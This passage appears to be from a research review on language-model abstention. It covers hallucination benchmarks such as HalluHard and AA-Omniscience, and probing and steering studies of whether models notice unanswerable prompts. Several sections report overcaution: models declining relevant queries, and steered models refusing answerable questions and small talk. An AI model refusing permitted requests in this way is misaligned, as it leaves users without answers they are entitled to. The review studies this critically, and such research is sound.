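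Because the plain and disguised queries are requests for the same things, the drop between them is mostly due to wording. Mistral and the largest Qwen-3 would have ranked equally on a test with only plain queries. But nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on disguised queries, so Mistral's advantage could come from either a better grasp of its role or practice on similar prompts.

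Abstention also varied by language. The largest Qwen-3 declined 28.7% of the disguised queries in English, 39.6% in Chinese and 61.6% in Hindi, while accepting at least 97% of relevant queries in each language. Translation may have weakened the disguise, since Lei and colleagues translated the disguised English queries instead of writing new ones. Mistral also declined more disguised queries in Hindi (96.8%), but it accepted only 49% of the relevant ones, so it was mostly declining more queries of both kinds.

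Reminders in the prompt helped models decline irrelevant queries. Directing the model back to the query improved this by up to 23%, while directing it back to the rules in its system prompt improved Llama-3.3 by 41% and Qwen-3 (30B) by 27%. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention, with little loss of precision, by using a system prompt that listed situations in which a model shouldn't answer. A developer who adds a reminder should also check how often the model accepts relevant queries, because models like Mistral already decline too many of them.

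### HalluHard: conversations with several turns

In most of the tests so far, the model answers one question at a time. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in longer conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each of the 950 conversations starts with a prepared question. Another language model then plays the user and asks follow-up questions based on the tested model's replies.

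Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge splits the replies into claims, finds the sources, reads them in full where necessary, and checks that each one exists and supports the claim. One model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA test but wrongly described its questions as time-sensitive, which counted as a hallucination. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

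Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, made unsupported claims at a rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. Errors became more common in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes. This is a real drop in performance within a conversation, and single-question tests would miss it. Part of the increase in errors could also come from the follow-up questions, if they tend to ask for more specific details than the opening question.

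In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues wanted to test whether replies were consistent with what a model had learned, which is hard when the training data is unknown. HalluLens, an earlier benchmark, built its questions from Wikipedia articles on the assumption that most leading models were trained on Wikipedia. But a reply that contradicts an article may agree with another document in the training data, so Fan and colleagues checked replies against the sources the models cited. They based research questions only on papers published by the end of 2023, which were probably in the models' training data. Half came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Citation counts are a sensible proxy for how often a paper appears in the training data, but they can't show that a particular model was trained on it.

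The hallucination rate here is the share of checkable claims that are unsupported, so it resembles selective risk. It doesn't measure how often a model should have declined, so it isn't directly comparable to the rates below, which leave out correct answers.

### AA-Omniscience: how often current models guess

The most recent public figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the firm's benchmark of factual knowledge, which then had 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at the benchmark's launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

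Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that models answer each question once, without tools, and that another language model marks the reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The measure closest to abstention is what Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the hallucination rate:

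incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model answered wrongly instead of holding back. "Guessing rate" is a more precise name for it. The published rates depend on how much effort the model was set to spend on reasoning:

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | November 2026 |
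| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 50% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | Current leaderboard |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October 2026 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and are for version 1.1. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which states version 1.1 for accuracy but no version for the guessing rate, which is presumably also for 1.1.

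The version matters because the questions changed. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models' overall scores were 2 points lower on average on the new version, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

The effort setting can matter more. At high effort, Carbon seemed to guess nearly three times as often as Argon, the earlier Gemini model, but at medium effort it guessed about as rarely. Carbon's training was the same at both settings, so a seven-point difference can arise without any difference in what a model has learned about declining.

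#### Why a high guessing rate can go with few errors

The guessing rate leaves out correct answers, so it can rise without any new errors. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 20. Its guessing rate is 20/40, or 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 15 of the questions it declined, it gets 75 right and 20 wrong, and declines 5. Its guessing rate is now 20/25, or 80%, although it makes the same errors.

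Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the effective reliability described earlier, or twice the utility at a threshold of 0.5. Together with accuracy or the guessing rate, it is enough to estimate the other scores. The estimates below treat partial answers as abstentions:

| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate | Selective risk | Utility at *t* = 0.5 | Utility at *t* = 0.9 |
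|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% | +0.34 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | +0.23 | +0.03 |

Fable 5.2 guesses more often than Opus 5.5 when it doesn't have the right answer, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong because it can answer more questions correctly. It is the most useful of the four models if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If answering is worthwhile only above 90% accuracy, both Claude models do worse than declining every question, and the two Gemini models do slightly better.

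A very low guessing rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%.

#### Why the rates don't measure a drop

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from one set of questions. Measuring a drop in performance would also require Astra's rate on questions like those in its abstention training. Carbon's 11% can't serve as that baseline, because the two models differ in knowledge, effort setting and probably every stage of training. Google may also have trained Carbon on many questions like those in the test, which would make the test close to in-distribution for Carbon.

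Even if we knew the guessing rate on both familiar and new questions, it could greatly understate how much less reliable the model's answers had become. In the earlier example of a confidence filter, harder questions raised selective risk from 14% to 40%. The guessing rate would have risen only from 7% (5 of 70) to 9% (8 of 88), because the model abstained on most of the extra questions it couldn't answer.

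The questions also test only factual recall, so they show how a model behaves when it lacks knowledge, but not when it has other reasons to abstain. Carbon could have a low rate on these questions and still calculate a drug dose for a dog of unknown weight.

Artificial Analysis can partly check whether models were trained on its questions, because it publishes some of them and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 launched, net scores across 86 models averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. A small gap was expected, because the firm had chosen the public questions to give matching results. The comparison will be more informative for later models, since one that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them.

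However, equal scores wouldn't show that the private questions are out of distribution. A developer could write thousands of its own questions in the same style, train a model to decline the ones it gets wrong, and improve its results on both sets equally. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues' training on half of a benchmark helped with the other half. Outsiders could learn more by testing question types that the developer has documented excluding from abstention training, or by getting access to the model from just before and just after that training.

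## Whether the model recognises the problem but answers anyway

When a model's weights are public, researchers can look inside it for the cause of a failure. Suppose a model invents a weight for a dog and calculates a dose. It may have had no internal sign that the weight was missing, or it may have had one and answered anyway. The replies look the same, but the remedies differ. A model that fails to recognise the gap needs to learn how, whereas one that fails to act might need only a reminder or a different threshold. ("Recognising" here is shorthand for having activations that distinguish unanswerable prompts from answerable ones.)

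Reasoning models sometimes write that a question lacks necessary information and then answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measured this on underspecified questions, using models that had undergone reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Thinking detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. Qwen therefore detected the problem but answered anyway on at least 14.2% of the questions. These cases made up at least 39% of Qwen's failures to abstain, and the equivalent share for DeepSeek was at least 25%. In the remaining failures, the models may not have recognised that information was missing.

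### What probing and steering can establish

A probe trained to separate answerable from unanswerable prompts tests whether the activations contain that information. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may rely on incidental cues, as Wagner's seem to have done on SelfAware. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because it could miss a more complex pattern, as Lavi and colleagues acknowledge about their single direction.

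A probe's high average accuracy can also hide prompts that the model fails to recognise as unanswerable. Suppose a probe identifies 80% of unanswerable prompts and the model declines 60%. The 20% that the probe misses could all be among the 40% that the model answers, in which case the probe finds an internal sign of recognition for only half of the wrongly answered prompts. Researchers should therefore report the probe's accuracy on the prompts the model wrongly answered.

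Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour. A common way to find one is to subtract averages:

*v* = average activation on unanswerable prompts − average activation on answerable prompts

The researcher then replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. If a positive *α* makes the model abstain more, a negative *α* makes it abstain less, and a random direction of the same size has little effect, then *v* influences abstention. But the added signal may be stronger than any that a real prompt produces, so the model may not normally rely on *v*. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reports that the change can also disturb related properties or leave some of the information it was meant to remove.

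A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes could read information from two models, but changing a single direction had a specific effect in only one. In the other, even removing 16 dimensions had no selective effect, apparently because the information was mixed up with the model's general abilities.

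*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) applied both methods to mathematics and code problems that break a formal rule. One problem is to find cot(−540°), which is undefined because it involves division by zero, but models sometimes answer 0. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated possible from impossible problems with an average AUROC of 0.939 before the model had written anything. In the strongest cases, the share of responses that changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher when steering along this direction than along a random one. This is good evidence that models can represent this kind of impossibility, but only Mistral-7B showed strong effects both ways.

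Du and Hu also found that this direction was nearly orthogonal to the one for safety refusals (average cosine 0.087). Son and colleagues found that the directions for knowledge and safety refusals were similar, but they used prompts that the models did refuse. The two results are compatible if models use the same mechanism for both kinds of refusal, but the internal signal of impossibility often fails to trigger it.

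To find the point at which models answer despite recognising a problem, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the scores that ten models gave to the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would abstain in 97.6% of cases, and it separated answerable from unanswerable prompts with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable prompts. Parts of the network in earlier layers favoured answering, and later parts counteracted them, often too weakly. Amplifying the later parts, even to 1,000 times their normal strength, hardly reduced the number of wrongly answered prompts. A small classifier that read the activations of all these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points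 more often than the model did, so the activations contained information that the model's decision didn't fully use.

### Reasoning models that find the flaw and carry on

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on SUM, the set of altered mathematics problems that Liang and colleagues later used for training. The prompt included instructions to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved.

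R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable test problems and invented an answer to 27.8%. On the other 55.3%, it was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit, often returning to the same flaw repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model recognised that a problem was unanswerable. First, they interrupted its reasoning and made it answer at once. In more than half of the cases that had run out of tokens, the model could then abstain correctly. Second, they asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of its explanations were right. However, that request is leading, because it reveals that the problem has a flaw.

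They also trained a linear probe for each layer on activations from the models' reasoning about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. At least in the weaker models, the probe must have correctly classified many problems that the model failed to decline. It may have relied partly on doubts the model had already written down, or on traces of how SUM's problems had been altered. Liu and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could do from the wording alone.

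Their remedy uses the probe as a monitor. When its estimate that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing, orders the model to abstain if its reasoning depends on anything unstated, and encourages it to finish early. The results were:

| Model | Unanswerable SUM problems declined | Answerable SUM problems solved | Unanswerable UMWP problems declined |
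|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 49.7% → 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 80.0% → 87.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 82.3% → 92.7% |

UMWP is a separate set of simpler word problems, so the gains there suggest some transfer within mathematics. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

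Much of the improvement came from the warning. Without it, early stopping raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate only to 26.1%, and the model invented answers more often than before. This is consistent with the model recognising the problem but failing to act on it, since a reminder was enough to change the outcome. But the warning also gives the model a hint from the probe, so some of the improvement may come from the probe detecting flaws that the model had missed. Inserting the same warning at random points would help separate the two effects.

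### A direction that also stops small talk

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction common to several kinds of unanswerable prompt. For each of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, they calculated one direction from passages that lacked the answer, one from unsolvable mathematics problems and one from questions with false premises. The three directions were related but far from identical, with cosines of 0.24 to 0.57. They then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best fits all three, which was almost the same as their average.

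Adding the combined direction made the models decline 88% to 93% of the TriviaQA questions they had previously answered. These questions have answers, so the result shows that the direction can make models abstain, but not that they abstain when they should. For example, when asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that there was no record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra.

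The next test used three new kinds of prompt that do call for abstention: subjective questions, ambiguous questions, and questions about recent or changing facts. Steering raised abstention to between 88% and 98% on each kind, from between 0% and 44%. Lim and colleagues also tried conversational openers, which give no reason to abstain. The table averages the three unanswerable sets:

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable prompts | Abstention on small talk |
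|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% → 94% | 14% → 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15% → 93% | 8% → 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9% → 94% | 8% → 86% |

Steering made the models withhold almost any sort of reply, including replies to small talk, which is the answerable control in the last column. Without that column, the results would look like excellent transfer to new reasons for abstaining. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", the steered Llama model objected that there was no earlier conversation or context. The gap between its two abstention rates shrank from 12 points to 4. Qwen seems more selective, but 13 of its 50 small-talk replies were malformed and counted as failures to abstain. Of the 37 valid replies, 32 (86%) were abstentions. Each set had only 50 prompts, but a rise from 8% to 86% is far too large to be due to chance.

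Despite the small-talk result, the direction may still be related to recognising unanswerable prompts. Steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt, so it could trigger abstention on small talk even if the model normally produced that signal only for unanswerable questions. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a broader tendency to withhold responses, but leave the question open. Subtracting the direction also weakened safety refusals, so a developer who steers abstention needs to test both behaviours.

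### Reading the signal or training the model to act on it

To find out whether a direction detects unanswerable prompts, researchers can leave the activations unchanged and measure how far they already point that way. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, did this with models whose original weights they kept frozen. They calculated a direction for whether a passage contained the answer to a question, then compared it with two trained methods. One was a small network that modifies the activations, and the other was LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights. The share of correct judgements for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four datasets, was:

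| Method | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

The fixed direction lost only 2.3 points on new datasets, while the trained methods did worse than simply asking the model. This is better evidence of recognition than steering can give, because half of the prompts were answerable. However, Luo and colleagues reset the direction's threshold for each new dataset, using the fact that exactly half of the prompts were unanswerable. The trained methods kept their original thresholds, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in what the methods could detect.

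Another of their experiments shows how much the cutoff matters. They trained the small network to choose between two answers and "cannot answer", using either αNLI, which asks which explanation of two observations is likelier, or MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the network trained on αNLI declined only 8% of the unanswerable prompts in HellaSwag, which asks how a described situation continues. The network trained on MuSiQue instead declined 70% of HellaSwag's answerable prompts and 91% of αNLI's.

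With the 7-billion-parameter model, the αNLI version declined 85% of HellaSwag's unanswerable prompts, and over-abstention by the MuSiQue version fell to 27% on HellaSwag and 26% on αNLI. Much of the remaining problem was that the model recognised unanswerable prompts but answered them anyway. The MuSiQue version's abstention score still ranked prompts well, and a new threshold raised its combined accuracy for answers and abstentions from 68.2% to 74.4% on HellaSwag and from 73.3% to 81.0% on αNLI. But the original model did slightly better with its threshold reset the same way, at 78.4% and 81.5%. Abstention training therefore transferred to the new datasets but gave no benefit over resetting the original model's threshold.

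The smaller model may also have had a weaker internal signal that a prompt was unanswerable. A fixed direction from αNLI separated answerable from unanswerable HellaSwag prompts with an AUROC of 0.75 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.93 at 7 billion. Both figures may overstate how well the models recognise missing information, because Luo and colleagues made the prompts unanswerable by replacing the context with unrelated text. A direction could partly separate the altered prompts by layer 11, which they consider too early for a real judgement about missing information.

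### Steering only when the signal is present

One way to keep a steered model from declining small talk is to steer only when it already shows some sign of abstaining. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Dr. No* on LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found one group of features that was more active when the model abstained and another that was more active when it answered correctly, then strengthened the first and weakened the second. The strength of the steering depended on how active the abstention features already were.

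Their main test used pairs of answerable and unanswerable multiple-choice questions, and counted a pair only if the model handled both correctly:

| Reason for abstaining | Unmodified model | Prompt encouraging abstention | Best confidence threshold | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 30.2% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
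| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |

Steering always improved on the unmodified model, but it was the best method only when the question didn't fit the image. According to the paper's text, steering beat the abstention prompt in all three cases, but the paper's results contradict this for the first two. Combining steering with the prompt gave 55.5% in the second case, so the two methods can complement each other.

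The features were also worst at detecting unanswerable questions when the right option was missing. Steering that depends on these features can't help much if they don't respond to the problem. Confidence thresholds worked better on these questions, so the model did have other useful information. The examples used to find the features included questions with the right option removed, but Hasanov and colleagues kept only unanswerable examples on which the model already abstained. This may have removed many of the hardest cases.

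Hasanov and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, on text-only questions. Features from SUM improved the balance between answering and abstaining on other mathematics problems, but not on MuSiQue. They suggest that a gap in a MuSiQue question becomes apparent only when the model tries to combine the facts. Their method reads and changes the activations before the model starts its reply, which may be before any sign of the problem has formed.
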